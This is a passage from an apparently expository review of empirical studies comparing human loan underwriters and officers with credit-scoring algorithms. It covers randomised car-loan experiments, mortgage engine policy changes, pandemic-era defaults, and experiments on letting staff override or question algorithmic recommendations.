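In relative terms, the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters' loans and defaulted 6.8% less often. Jansen and colleagues measured profit as the present value of everything the lender collected, minus what it paid for the loan, as a share of what it paid. Human underwriters' loans returned 26.4% on this measure, and the machine's returned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's default rate was 1.6 points lower, from a base of about 23.5%. Its interest rates were also 0.44 points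 higher, on an average of nearly 19%, so cheaper loans do not explain the lower default rate.

In the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the lender randomised about 2 million applications, of which roughly 7% became loans on its books, according to slides they presented in 2021. The abstract of their 2020 working paper refers to 140,000 randomly assigned applications, but that is the number of loans. Randomisation makes the applications comparable but not the loans, because before a loan exists an underwriter has chosen to bid, set a price and won the auction. The experiment therefore compares two portfolios built from equivalent streams of applications, and it cannot show how the same borrower would have repaid under each kind of underwriter.

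A lender can also raise its profit per loan by making fewer loans. In one large subsample in the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the machine made 48.8% of the loans. If the lender split applications evenly and the loans were of similar size, the machine made about 5% fewer loans than people did, so its 10% higher profit per loan meant only about 5% more total profit.

About two-fifths of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers forecast the remaining payments using a default model trained on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans. The result doesn't seem to depend on these forecasts. Among the 18,887 loans whose full term fell within the data, the profit gap was 2.5 points and the default gap was 1.7 points.

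Indarte (2021), in a discussion of the paper with the same title, raised the more basic problem that the researchers had no data on rejected applicants. They couldn't check that the two streams looked alike before anyone made a decision, so they had to rely on the lender having randomised properly.

### Why the gap grew

The human underwriters and the machine used the same kinds of facts in different ways. The lender gave its underwriters guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, with a price for each tier. Tiers are crude because a borrower who barely qualifies for one pays the same rate as a borrower who nearly qualifies for the next one up. The machine applied an equation to the borrower's details, using weights from a regression on past defaults.

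The table shows how much more profit, in percentage points, the machine's loans earned than the human underwriters' loans, with borrowers sorted into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio.

| | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The gap was largest for the riskiest borrowers, about twice what it was for the safest. Even where borrowers had both a high score and low debt, the machine's loans earned 2.6 points more, so the article's abstract slightly overstates how well people did when it describes them and the machine as performing similarly on low-risk, simple loans.

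Complexity, rather than risk, may explain why the machine outperformed people by more on some loans. Jansen and colleagues measured each loan's complexity as the size of the error a default model could be expected to make on that kind of loan, estimated from loans made before the experiment. The machine's advantage grew with complexity, and when they entered complexity and predicted default risk in the same regression, only complexity was associated with a larger advantage. They attribute this to people's limited capacity to weigh many interacting facts at once, which hurts their decisions most when the facts are hardest to interpret.

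The other explanation is a conflict of interest. Indarte notes that the underwriters earned $41 a contract on average, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. Someone paid per contract wants to win the auction, and the easiest way to win is to bid too low a rate.

This was visible in how underwriters responded to one of the lender's rules. To lend a high-risk borrower more than 125% of the car's value, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, which made the bid less likely to win. Human-underwritten loans bunched just below 125%, and the borrowers there had lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies than those with human-underwritten loans at nearby ratios. Within three years, these loans had defaulted 6.5 points more often than the nearby ones. The machine's loans showed no such rise. Just below 125%, the machine's profit advantage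 was 7.5 points, nearly three times the overall figure.

Dealers could have produced some of this bunching by overstating what a car was worth. To check, the researchers predicted each car's book value from its model, age, mileage and remaining warranty. They found no sign that values were more inflated just below 125%, whether a person or a machine underwrote the loan.

The two explanations are hard to separate completely. Indarte suggested that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, so the conflict of interest could partly explain the complexity result. One test would be whether the bunching was stronger among complex loans. The answer would help lenders because better-designed pay could reduce a conflict of interest but would do little for limited capacity.

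Jansen and colleagues also tested for racial differences, using the racial make-up of the workforce in the dealership's postal area. The profit gap was about the same in areas with larger shares of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers as elsewhere. This test is crude because it uses the dealer's location instead of the borrower's race, and similar profit gaps are weak evidence about who was refused.

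The human underwriters in this experiment had tiers and guidelines but did not see the machine's assessment. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether seeing the assessment would have helped them price loans better, or whether they would have made it worse by changing it. Underwriters also have few chances to gather soft information in car lending through dealers. Indarte wondered whether an algorithm would do as well in small-business lending, where such information matters more.

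### Earlier comparisons in the United States

Earlier research found a similar result. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, examined another large car-finance company as it adopted automated credit scoring. Profit rose by roughly a thousand dollars a loan. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering larger or more generous loans to safe ones. The study compared profits before and after adoption, so other changes at the company could have contributed to the gain.

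Gates, Perry and Zorn had run a more direct test for Freddie Mac, in which people and an automated underwriting engine rated the same mortgage files. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reproduced the results. Freddie Mac had bought the nearly 1,000 loans in the sample, which dated from 1993 and 1994, from a major lender as part of an affordable-housing initiative. Human underwriters had assessed them without an engine. The researchers then ran the files through reconstructions of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Freddie Mac's engine and checked which loans had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001.

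In the table, a delinquency rate of 1 is the average for the whole sample.

| Engine's rating | Human rating | Share of loans (1995 engine) | Delinquency (1995 engine) | Share of loans (2000 engine) | Delinquency (2000 engine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24% | 0.21 | 45% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 21% | 0.21 | 43% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Accept | 28% | 1.75 | 7% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 28% | 1.52 | 6% | 2.55 |

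When the 1995 engine and the underwriters disagreed, the engine was right far more often. Loans that only the engine accepted performed as well as loans both accepted, while loans that only the underwriters accepted performed about eight times worse.

When the rows are combined, the loans that underwriters accepted had a delinquency rate of about 1.03, and those they flagged had a rate of about 0.96, so their ratings did not predict delinquency in this sample. The newer engine was more accurate than the older one and also accepted more of the loans, 87% compared with 45%.

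There are good reasons not to generalise from this test. The researchers worked for the company that owned the engine, and the sample was small. It also contained only loans that a lender had made, which creates the problem of missing outcomes, since nobody can observe how a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender may have made flagged loans only when something else favoured the borrower, which would make the flagged group look safer than a typical flagged applicant. The underwriters also rated the files before engines were widespread, so the test is of little use for judging an underwriter today who sees an engine's findings first.

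### Loan officers and simulated rules in China

Two studies of Chinese lenders appear to contradict each other. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu 2020) used more than 30,000 small-business loans from 2011 to 2015. The lender assigned borrowers to loan officers at random and charged everyone about the same interest rate, 24% to 25% a year, so the officer's main decision was how much to lend. The average loan was about $8,000. Officers saw a file of recorded facts and could phone the borrower to learn more.

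Liu trained a machine-learning model on part of the data to predict repayment, then tested a rule that shifted the larger loans to the borrowers with the highest predicted chance of repaying. On loans kept out of the training data, this rule would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

Loan officers seem to have missed a lot of the information in the file. Liu identified 147 variables that helped predict repayment, but individual officers used only 25 to 56. A weighted sum of the variables an officer used explained nearly 90% of the variation in that officer's decisions. A weighted sum of all 147 explained only 66% of the variation in the model's predictions, because the model also used combinations and thresholds. Officers also overreacted to striking bad news. A large negative figure in the accounts does signal risk (28% of defaulters had one, against 16% of non-defaulters),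 but officers cut loan sizes by more than the risk justified.

The same officers were good at gathering soft information. For each one, Liu built a second model that predicted the officer's own decisions from the recorded facts, and treated whatever the model could not predict as the effect of soft information. This unexplained part strongly predicted how the loan turned out, which it should not have done if it reflected only mood or carelessness. Officers also gathered more soft information after seeing a striking figure, presumably because a phone call was most useful then.

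Liu's rule was never used to decide a real application. Its 38% gain depends on estimating how borrowers would have repaid larger or smaller loans than they got, and a larger loan can be harder to repay. The comparison also covers only how much to lend to people whom officers had approved, not whom to approve.

Wang found that the average loan officer at a Chinese lender earned it just over $35 more profit per loan than an algorithm would have, and cost about $11 per loan. Some officers earned the lender less than the algorithm would have. *Should credit checks be automated?*, Wang's summary on the World Economic Forum's website of a 2014 job-market paper, described about 32,000 of the lender's borrowers, who were households and small businesses taking unsecured loans. Officers saw the whole file, including a credit score, before choosing an amount. The algorithm used over 700 recorded facts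 about each borrower.

The results probably conflict partly because the officers saw different information. Wang's officers had a credit score and added their own knowledge to it, while Liu's lender had no algorithm for rating borrowers, so its officers had to work out the risk from raw facts. Both results make sense if people are poor at combining recorded facts but good at discovering unrecorded ones. Wang's comparison is closer to overriding than the others in this section, although the officers received a score rather than a verdict and had no recommended loan size to depart from.

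A better algorithm might still beat the officers. Wang argued that this was unlikely because the algorithm in the study had the unfair advantage of access to the loans' outcomes. But that access doesn't help a model too simple to capture the patterns in the outcomes, and Liu's results suggest that complicated patterns mattered. Neither study shows how a modern model would compare with officers who could see its output.

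### When mortgage policy moves cases to the engine

US mortgage policy allows another kind of comparison because officials sometimes change which applications a person must assess. From April 2013, the FHA required manual underwriting, in which a person assesses the file under written rules, for borrowers with both a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43%. Its TOTAL scorecard could only return "refer" for these applicants, regardless of the rest of the file. In August 2016, the FHA lifted the requirement but left the underlying algorithm unchanged, so TOTAL could accept these applicants again.

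Gao, Yi and Zhang, in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, studied home-purchase loans from the year before and the year after the change. Before it, loans above the 43% ratio made up 8% to 9% of lending to borrowers with scores below 620. Their share reached 23% within two months of the change and nearly 37% within five.

Some of this lending replaced smaller loans that people would have taken just under the limit. To separate it from new lending, Gao and colleagues used borrowers with scores above 620, whom the rule had never affected, to estimate how debt ratios would have been distributed without the change. They concluded that total lending to low-score borrowers rose by 10.3%.

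If manual underwriting had been screening out riskier borrowers, the extra loans should have performed worse than earlier loans with the same recorded characteristics. Gao and colleagues found no detectable rise in serious delinquency within two years, even in the areas where unemployment rose most. Borrowers in this group were still riskier than the average FHA borrower, so lending more to them slightly raised the programme's overall risk. The researchers estimated that the FHA could cover the cost by raising its annual insurance premium by about 0.02 percentage points.

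They offered two explanations, which can both be true. The recorded facts may already capture most of what matters for these borrowers, so the extra documents and judgement added little. Lenders may also have been avoiding manual files because they feared that the FHA would hold them liable for an underwriter's mistakes, and an engine's acceptance would ease that fear. Lending to low-score borrowers grew by 16% at banks, which tend to be more wary of legal risk, and by 11% at other lenders, which supports the second explanation. Staff shortages don't seem to be the reason, because lending grew more where lenders were less busy.

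Lending grew by 11% among White borrowers and 1% among Black borrowers, and by 14% among higher-income borrowers and 4% among lower-income borrowers. Gao and colleagues used a model of supply and demand to attribute only about a third of the racial difference to lenders' approval decisions, and the rest to differences in loan demand.

This policy removed a requirement to do the slower, more document-heavy kind of review. Lenders could still deny an applicant whom the engine had accepted, and their staff still checked documents. The study is therefore better evidence about compulsory manual underwriting than about voluntary overrides, where an underwriter picks out a file because something about it seems wrong. Cooley and Booth-Dornfeld (2019), in *HUD updates FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard*, reported that the FHA would again send more applicants with low scores and high debts to manual underwriting,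 although Gao and colleagues found that this had little effect on lending to the group they studied.

Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied a change to the verdicts of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. The engine had contained undisclosed restrictions on applicants with high debt-to-income ratios, because false or incomplete records of income and debt before the financial crisis had made those ratios hard to trust. Fannie Mae removed the restrictions in July 2017, when better data was available. Before then, only about half of applications with a ratio above 45% received an approving verdict. Afterwards, their approval rate was similar to that of other applications.

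Rahman compared counties that relied heavily on this engine with those that relied on it less. The estimates imply that lenders' approval rate would have risen by 5 percentage points in a county that used it for every mortgage. Again, delinquency did not noticeably increase. Many of the applicants the restrictions had held back were evidently able to repay.

Approvals rose less in counties with more loan officers per applicant, which is the most interesting finding for overrides. Officers there may already have been helping sound applicants get past an unfavourable verdict, so the update made less difference. Lenders in those counties may also have been more willing to refuse people whom the engine now approved. County averages can't distinguish these explanations, and counties with many loan officers may differ in other ways. An approving verdict also means that a lender can sell the loan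 to Fannie Mae, so some lenders may have responded to the prospect of a sale rather than to new information about the borrower.

### Car lending after COVID-19 began

Models learn from past loans, so they may perform poorly when conditions change suddenly. Khoei (2025) tested this in *When Models Fail*, using US car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Federal rules require companies that sell securities backed by car loans to publish data on each loan, including whether a person or an automated system underwrote it.

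At most of these lenders, the system first approves, rejects or refers each application. A credit analyst then decides the referred ones without seeing all the factors behind the system's recommendation. The analysts therefore get the difficult files, so comparing their loans directly with the ones the system approved would be unfair.

Khoei used credit-score thresholds at two lenders to compare similar applications decided by people and by machines. At Nissan's finance arm, the share of loans with automated underwriting jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. A Nissan borrower with a score of 721 is hardly different from one with 719, but is more likely to get an automated decision. If nothing else changes at the threshold, any jump in defaults should come from automation.

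Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human underwriting for loans made before the pandemic. For loans made after it began, automation raised defaults by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36. In data extending three years past the start of the pandemic, the gap narrowed, as one would expect if lenders had retrained their models on newer loans.

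These effects are very large for a sample in which only 2.7% of borrowers defaulted within 36 months. They are so large because the method essentially divides the difference in default rates between loans on the two sides of a threshold by the difference in their chance of automated underwriting. During the pandemic period, that second difference was only about 5.5 points after the controls, so the 14.3-point estimate corresponds to a difference in default rates of about 0.8 points. The division also magnifies errors. If something unrelated to automation raised defaults by 0.2 points above the threshold, it would add about 3.6 points to the estimate. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, and the result applies only to borrowers near these scores.

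Khoei checked whether the borrowers had changed and found no meaningful shift between the two groups in income, the presence of a co-borrower, or the checking of income and employment. Loan terms did shift, and during the pandemic automated loans were larger relative to the car's value and ran longer than those that analysts approved. Khoei infers that analysts grew more careful because they realised that government relief had inflated credit scores and could anticipate layoffs in some industries. That is plausible, but the data don't include the analysts' reasons. Automated loans also carried higher interest rates after the pandemic began, which could have caused some of the extra defaults by making the loans harder to repay.

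A broader comparison found a smaller difference in the same direction. Defaults at lenders that relied entirely on automation rose by 1.2 points within 12 months and 2.6 points within 36 months, relative to lenders that used both methods. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or small down payments. But lenders choose how much to automate, and the two groups had different customers, so the pandemic might have affected their borrowers differently regardless of how the loans were underwritten.

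The pre-pandemic result is consistent with the randomised experiment. Jansen and colleagues studied borrowers who paid interest of around 19%, while those in Khoei's threshold sample paid 3.3% on average. Machines had their biggest advantage with the riskiest borrowers, and the thresholds at Nissan and Volkswagen apply to much less risky ones.

Khoei's pandemic result is harder to reconcile with the FHA evidence, where loans that the engine could accept continued to perform well even in areas of rising unemployment. Timing probably explains much of the difference. The FHA loans dated from 2015 to 2017, so the engine had assessed them in ordinary conditions, before some of the borrowers ran into trouble. Khoei's results concern decisions made after the shock, when recent credit scores and past repayment patterns had become less reliable. Local rises in unemployment may also appear many times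 in a model's training data, unlike a pandemic with mass payment relief.

Khoei cites two other studies of the period. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) found that online small-business lenders in the United States cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 because they could no longer trust their models. So people at even heavily automated lenders could overrule the whole system at once, if not on individual applications. Bao and Huang (2021) found that in China, delinquency rose sharply on existing loans from financial technology companies but stayed stable on bank loans, though the two kinds of lender may have had very different customers.

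Models can also become outdated without a crisis. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2006 that the data behind the FHA's scorecard were 12 years old when the agency introduced it, and that the agency had no formal plan for regular updates.

Khoei found that during the pandemic, lenders using both methods reduced the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points, and suggests that this was because analysts had little spare time and new ones take long to train. A lender that wants human judgement available in a crisis may therefore have to keep paying analysts in ordinary years, when their judgement adds little for borrowers with good credit and, on the experimental evidence, does worse than the machine with risky ones.

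## Experiments that let people change the machine's recommendation

Lenders that involve people in the decision usually show them the machine's output and let them change it. To measure the effect of letting people make changes, a researcher has to randomly vary who may change the output, how easily they can change it, or what they can see when they decide. The most detailed experiment of this kind involved trade credit, the time a supplier gives a business customer to pay for goods.

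### A slider for suppliers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with 428 suppliers that used Credit2B, a platform that rates business customers. The suppliers upload their customers' balances and late payments every month. Credit2B adds credit-bureau files, financial statements and other data, and a neural network (a type of machine-learning model) predicts whether each customer will pay on time, producing a score from 0 to 100. To recommend a credit line, the platform estimates the most a perfect customer of that size could owe the supplier, then reduces that amount according to the score.

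Before the experiment, suppliers saw the recommended credit line as a single fixed number. On 30 November 2018, half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider that started at the machine's figure and ran from "conservative" to "aggressive". They were told by email and in a webinar to move it if they had private information about a customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew an experiment was under way.

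Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation. Just before the launch, the amounts suppliers lent differed from the recommended credit lines by about 51% on average in both groups. But many of them needed a Credit2B report to document each approval, and their employers limited how far they could depart from it. Moving the slider changed the recommended line in the report, so lending a different amount no longer conflicted with it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making overrides easier, rather than comparing human decisions with machine decisions.

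After the launch, the gap between what suppliers lent and the credit line the machine recommended grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the control group. For a recommended line of $100,000, that is about $18,000 further from the recommendation, in either direction. The difference was 13 points in a stricter comparison of suppliers lending to the same customer in the same month. Costello and colleagues inferred these gaps from what customers owed, because the platform didn't save the slider's position.

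The increases in credit were much larger than the cuts, and the slider group shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Total lending showed no detectable change, so Costello and colleagues conclude that suppliers made many small cuts to fund a smaller number of large increases. That is plausible over three months, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of around 30%.

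At least some of the changes seem to have reflected soft information. Suppliers had written a comment about the customer in 18% of the cases with large departures and 6% of those with small ones. One comment recorded a rumour that a customer had lost its own largest customer. Departures also grew more for newer customers than for older ones. Suppliers told the researchers that they investigate customers most closely at the start of a relationship, when the model has the fewest past transactions to learn from.

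### Repayment and new orders

To test whether the changes were good, Costello and colleagues fixed each supplier's mix of customers as it stood in December 2018 and tracked how those customers did in January and February. If a supplier had shifted credit towards customers who were about to pay more promptly, its average would improve.

The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the slider group than in the control group. "Contested" customers are those with more suppliers than the median customer. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

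| | All customers | Private firms, no social media | Private firms on social media | Contested customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of current balance turning late (points) | −13.0 | −17.8 | (−4.5) | (+24.9) |
| Chance of going to a collection agency (points) | −0.6 | −0.9 | (−0.2) | +0.2 |
| Score from Experian, a credit bureau (out of 100) | +2.8 | +3.9 | (+1.0) | (−0.8) |
| Credit2B score (out of 100) | +2.5 | +1.7 | (+0.8) | −1.2 |

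The improvement was concentrated among very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. Among private firms with an account, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues infer that the model already gets useful information from such unconventional sources. Firms on social media may also differ in other ways, such as size, that make them easier to rate. The very opaque firms made up only about 11% of the records on private firms in the comparison of suppliers lending to the same customer.

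The evidence that overriding did harm among contested customers is weaker. Late payments rose by 25 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The likelihood of collection rose by a small but significant amount. The Credit2B score fell significantly, while the Experian score did not, but the Credit2B score is less reliable because the platform calculates it partly from the suppliers' own lending.

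Suppliers may have accepted this risk on purpose to win business. The slider group's later orders rose by 0.68 more than the control group's on a logarithmic scale. The paper reports this as 68%, but it corresponds to about 97%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to more than 270%, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The order data cover each supplier's whole business and include customers' projections, so they can't show that contested customers placed the extra orders. A near doubling would also be hard to reconcile with unchanged total lending, unless many of the goods had not yet shipped.

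Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. An automated search for the groups where the slider changed lending most picked out similar customers, namely private firms with at most one social media account and at least four suppliers. But that search measured departures from the recommendation, not repayment. Costello also sits on the platform's advisory board.

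### Why households may be different

Suppliers probably know more about their customers than most household lenders do. They see frequent orders, hear about demand and may visit the premises, whereas a mortgage loan officer may deal with an applicant only once. The household borrower most like a very opaque firm is someone with little credit history, who can still usually produce payslips and bank statements.

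Mistakes are also easier to reverse in trade credit than in mortgage lending. Trade credit generally carries no interest and rolls over often, so the supplier mainly decides how much to allow and can reduce the amount when the customer next orders. A mortgage underwriter approves or denies a loan that may last 30 years.

Finally, a supplier also profits from selling the goods, so a customer who pays late can still be worth having. Few household lenders have this second source of profit, except those tied to a seller, such as a carmaker's finance arm. But the contested customers do have a counterpart in household credit, the risky car-loan borrowers to whom underwriters seem to have offered overly generous terms.

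### Showing evaluators the model's reasons

A slider makes it easier to override recommendations but doesn't help the user choose which ones to change. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested whether more information would help. In a field experiment, human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together under four conditions. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. Joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, by an amount that varied across the conditions.

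According to Lu's interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective and more effective, but not much more frequent. Wrongful rejections fell without a significant rise in approvals of people who later defaulted. Of these results, the fall in wrongful rejections depends most on the experiment's design, because of the problem of missing outcomes.

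The experiment's four conditions varied what evaluators could see, not how sceptical the lender told them to be. The experiment is therefore evidence for disclosing reasons. It doesn't show that urging staff to disagree would help, although the interview describes the officers as having been encouraged to question the algorithm.

Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm at the right times mainly when its recommendation seemed to contradict the factors it displayed. For example, it might recommend declining an applicant but list a steady job and a clean repayment record as the main factors. Seeing those factors gives the evaluator a reason to look again, which the recommendation alone would not. Evaluators also disagreed because they generally judged applicants differently from the algorithm, but Wang and colleagues found that these differences did not improve the joint decisions.

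Evaluators who override an algorithm too often can add more errors than they remove. If the algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, an evaluator who overrides 50 verdicts and is right about 35 removes 35 errors and adds 15, leaving 80. One who overrides 200 and is right about 80 removes 80 errors but adds 120, leaving 140. If all errors are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct, and a more accurate algorithm leaves fewer mistakes to find.

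In lending, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. If a default loses ten times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even default rate is 1/11, or about 9%. A low-side override is worthwhile only if the applicant's chance of default is below 9%, and a high-side override is worthwhile whenever it is above 9%. A lender could therefore profit from high-side overrides even if most of the people it refused would have repaid, and even though those overrides would lower the number of correct decisions.

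*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a related two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information evaluators received, whether people and the machine worked together, and whether the machine explained itself. People did not improve on the machine when they had only a large volume of information or only explanations. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced defaults compared with the machine's decisions alone.

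Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking. The explanation drew evaluators' attention to a feature of the application, and the larger file let them connect it with other, overlooked features. A thin file would have given them nothing to connect it with. Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people recheck cases whose features form no clear pattern. Lenders commonly refer borderline files to staff instead, on the assumption that people are most useful where the machine is least certain.

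Combining more information with explanations also reduced gender gaps. This is encouraging because a larger file could give a biased evaluator more excuses to refuse someone. The benefit appeared only when explanations came with extensive information, so the result doesn't show that explanations reduce bias on their own. The two field experiments share two researchers and much of their design, so they are not fully independent evidence.

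### Risk predictions in the laboratory

Laboratory studies have been less favourable to human judgement. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an experiment on pretrial release and lending. In the lending half, 732 online workers in the United States each read about 40 loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and estimated the chance of default in steps of 10 percentage points. The loans dated from 2015, so the researchers knew how each had turned out.

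Participants earned $2 plus up to $2 for accuracy. For a prediction *p* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 for a default and 0 for full repayment, the score was:

score = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

Someone who predicted a 30% chance of default would score 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if they defaulted. The table gives average scores for several versions of the task.

| What participants saw | Average score |
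|---|---|
| The loan only | 0.757 |
| The model's prediction, then the actual outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| The model's prediction | 0.802 |
| The loan first, then the model's prediction before a final answer | 0.813 |
| *Model without a person* | 0.823 |

The model helped participants, but on average they still scored below it in every version. They tended to score higher in the versions where people copied its prediction more often. Participants also could not judge how well they or the model were doing, and in two versions the more confident participants were less accurate.

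Asking participants for an initial prediction worked best, partly because they evidently learned from comparing their own answers with the model's on earlier loans. Even before seeing the model's answer for a given loan, they scored 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model. Telling participants how each loan turned out had the opposite effect. After the first loan, they gave predictions of 0% almost three times as often, apparently because they had begun to guess the outcome instead of estimating the risk. A lender that trains underwriters with stories of individual defaults might run into the same problem.

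One version listed the features that had pushed the model's prediction up or down. This did not make participants significantly more accurate than the prediction alone. Green and Chen also measured how strongly the model influenced each answer:

influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

Here *b* is the average prediction by people who never saw the model, and *r* is the model's prediction. If *b* is 40%, *r* is 20% and a participant predicts 30%, the influence is 0.5. In the version of the loan task with explanations, the model influenced participants more when its predictions were better. This did not happen in any other version of the loan task.

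A more accurate prediction can still lead to a different lending policy. Green and Chen tested this with 2,140 online participants in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). Some participants decided on pretrial release and others on government loans for home improvements. Such a loan programme has to weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes, so Green and Chen separated each participant's estimate of the risk from their decision.

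Showing a risk score made the estimates more accurate, but it also made participants less willing to lend at every level of risk they perceived. For example, if two people both think an applicant has a 20% chance of default, the one who has seen a risk score is more likely to refuse. This shift reduced the amount of aid by 8.3%. If underwriters react in the same way, an engine that displays a probability of default could cause extra high-side overrides even among staff who accept its figure. An engine that returned only an approving verdict might not, since the verdict doesn't draw attention to default.

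### Professionals overseeing biased recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with professionals instead of online workers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The half who worked in banking chose whom to lend to, and the others chose whom to hire.

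The "loans" came from a game played earlier by 528 members of the public. Each received the equivalent of €4.30, which was then tripled, and could return as much as they liked. The bankers saw 12 pairs of these borrowers, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and picked one from each pair. Each banker was paid the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had returned, which averaged €4.40.

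A third of the professionals decided without recommendations. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest from a "fair" model that did not. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

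Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Some participants overrode its recommendations to suit their own preferences, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country. A protected trait removed from a model can therefore still affect the final decision if the person deciding can see it.

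In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice 55% of the time. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the recommendation about half the time, so participants were far from following it blindly. A recommendation can still sway choices that are close or that already suit the person's preferences.

The payment scheme may also have weakened the effect of the warning about discrimination. Bankers earned more if the borrower returned more and earned nothing for being fair, so they had reason to follow any recommendation that seemed to predict repayment. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

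### Why the field and laboratory results differ

| Experiment | Who decided | What was at stake | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Suppliers' credit staff | Real trade credit | Late payment, credit scores and orders |
| Wang and colleagues | Loan evaluators | Real loan applications | Quality of joint decisions |
| Lu and Zhang | Microloan evaluators | Real microloans | Defaults and gender gaps |
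| Green and Chen, 2019 | Online workers | Bonus of up to $2 | Accuracy of predictions |
| Green and Chen, 2021 | Online participants | Simulated government loans | Willingness to lend |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Banking and HR professionals | A few euros | Choices by gender and nationality |

The studies probably differ most in what people knew. In the 2019 laboratory study, participants saw the same seven facts about each loan that the model used, so they could beat it only by weighing those facts better, which loan officers in China did badly in the small-business study. The suppliers with the slider had their own knowledge of their customers, and the microloan evaluators beat the machine only when they had a lot of information. Observational evidence from small-business lending is consistent with this. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that officers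 added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information.

Laboratory and field experiments also count mistakes differently. In the laboratory, changing the model's risk estimate from 20% to 30% affects the participant's score on every loan. At a lender that approves anyone below 40%, the same change would not affect the decision. Field experiments with approve-or-decline decisions don't count such changes, so people can look worse in the laboratory than they would at a lender. The laboratory has the advantage of using loans that had already ended, so their outcomes were known.

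Professional experience is a weaker explanation. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not stop a biased model, despite an explicit warning. Green and Chen cite evidence that financial professionals are more prone than laypeople to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. But the bankers were judging strangers in a game, without the documents, phone calls or managers they would have at work, so the experiment shows little about how well they use soft information.

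The microloan and Joint Research Centre results differ on gender. The bankers had the same six facts as the generic model and could have corrected its bias only by deliberately favouring women it had marked down. The microloan evaluators had more information, which could show that an applicant was a better risk than the machine had estimated. Correcting a factual mistake is easier than giving up a prediction that might be profitable, so oversight may reduce bias more when the bias comes from missing information than when the model uses a protected trait directly.

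The findings on explanations conflict less than they first appear to. In the field, explanations made overrides more selective. In the 2019 laboratory study, they led people to rely more on the model when its loan predictions were better, though overall accuracy did not detectably improve. But the laboratory result is fragile, because it was the only positive one in ten tests across the loan and pretrial tasks, and a result that strong would appear by chance in about 6% of such sets of ten. In the pretrial task, people who saw explanations relied less on the model when its predictions were better.

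## What lenders' files and staff show about why verdicts are changed

Experiments can measure what happens when a lender makes overriding easier, but they are less useful for explaining why staff override in their ordinary work. Staff may know something about the applicant that the software doesn't. They may want the loan to go through because of their pay, their targets or a personal connection. Or they may act out of habit, which here includes distrust of the software, rules of thumb from past cases and tiredness. Internal loan files and interviews offer some evidence on all three motives, although a single override can easily involve more than one of them.

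### A lender that brought people back

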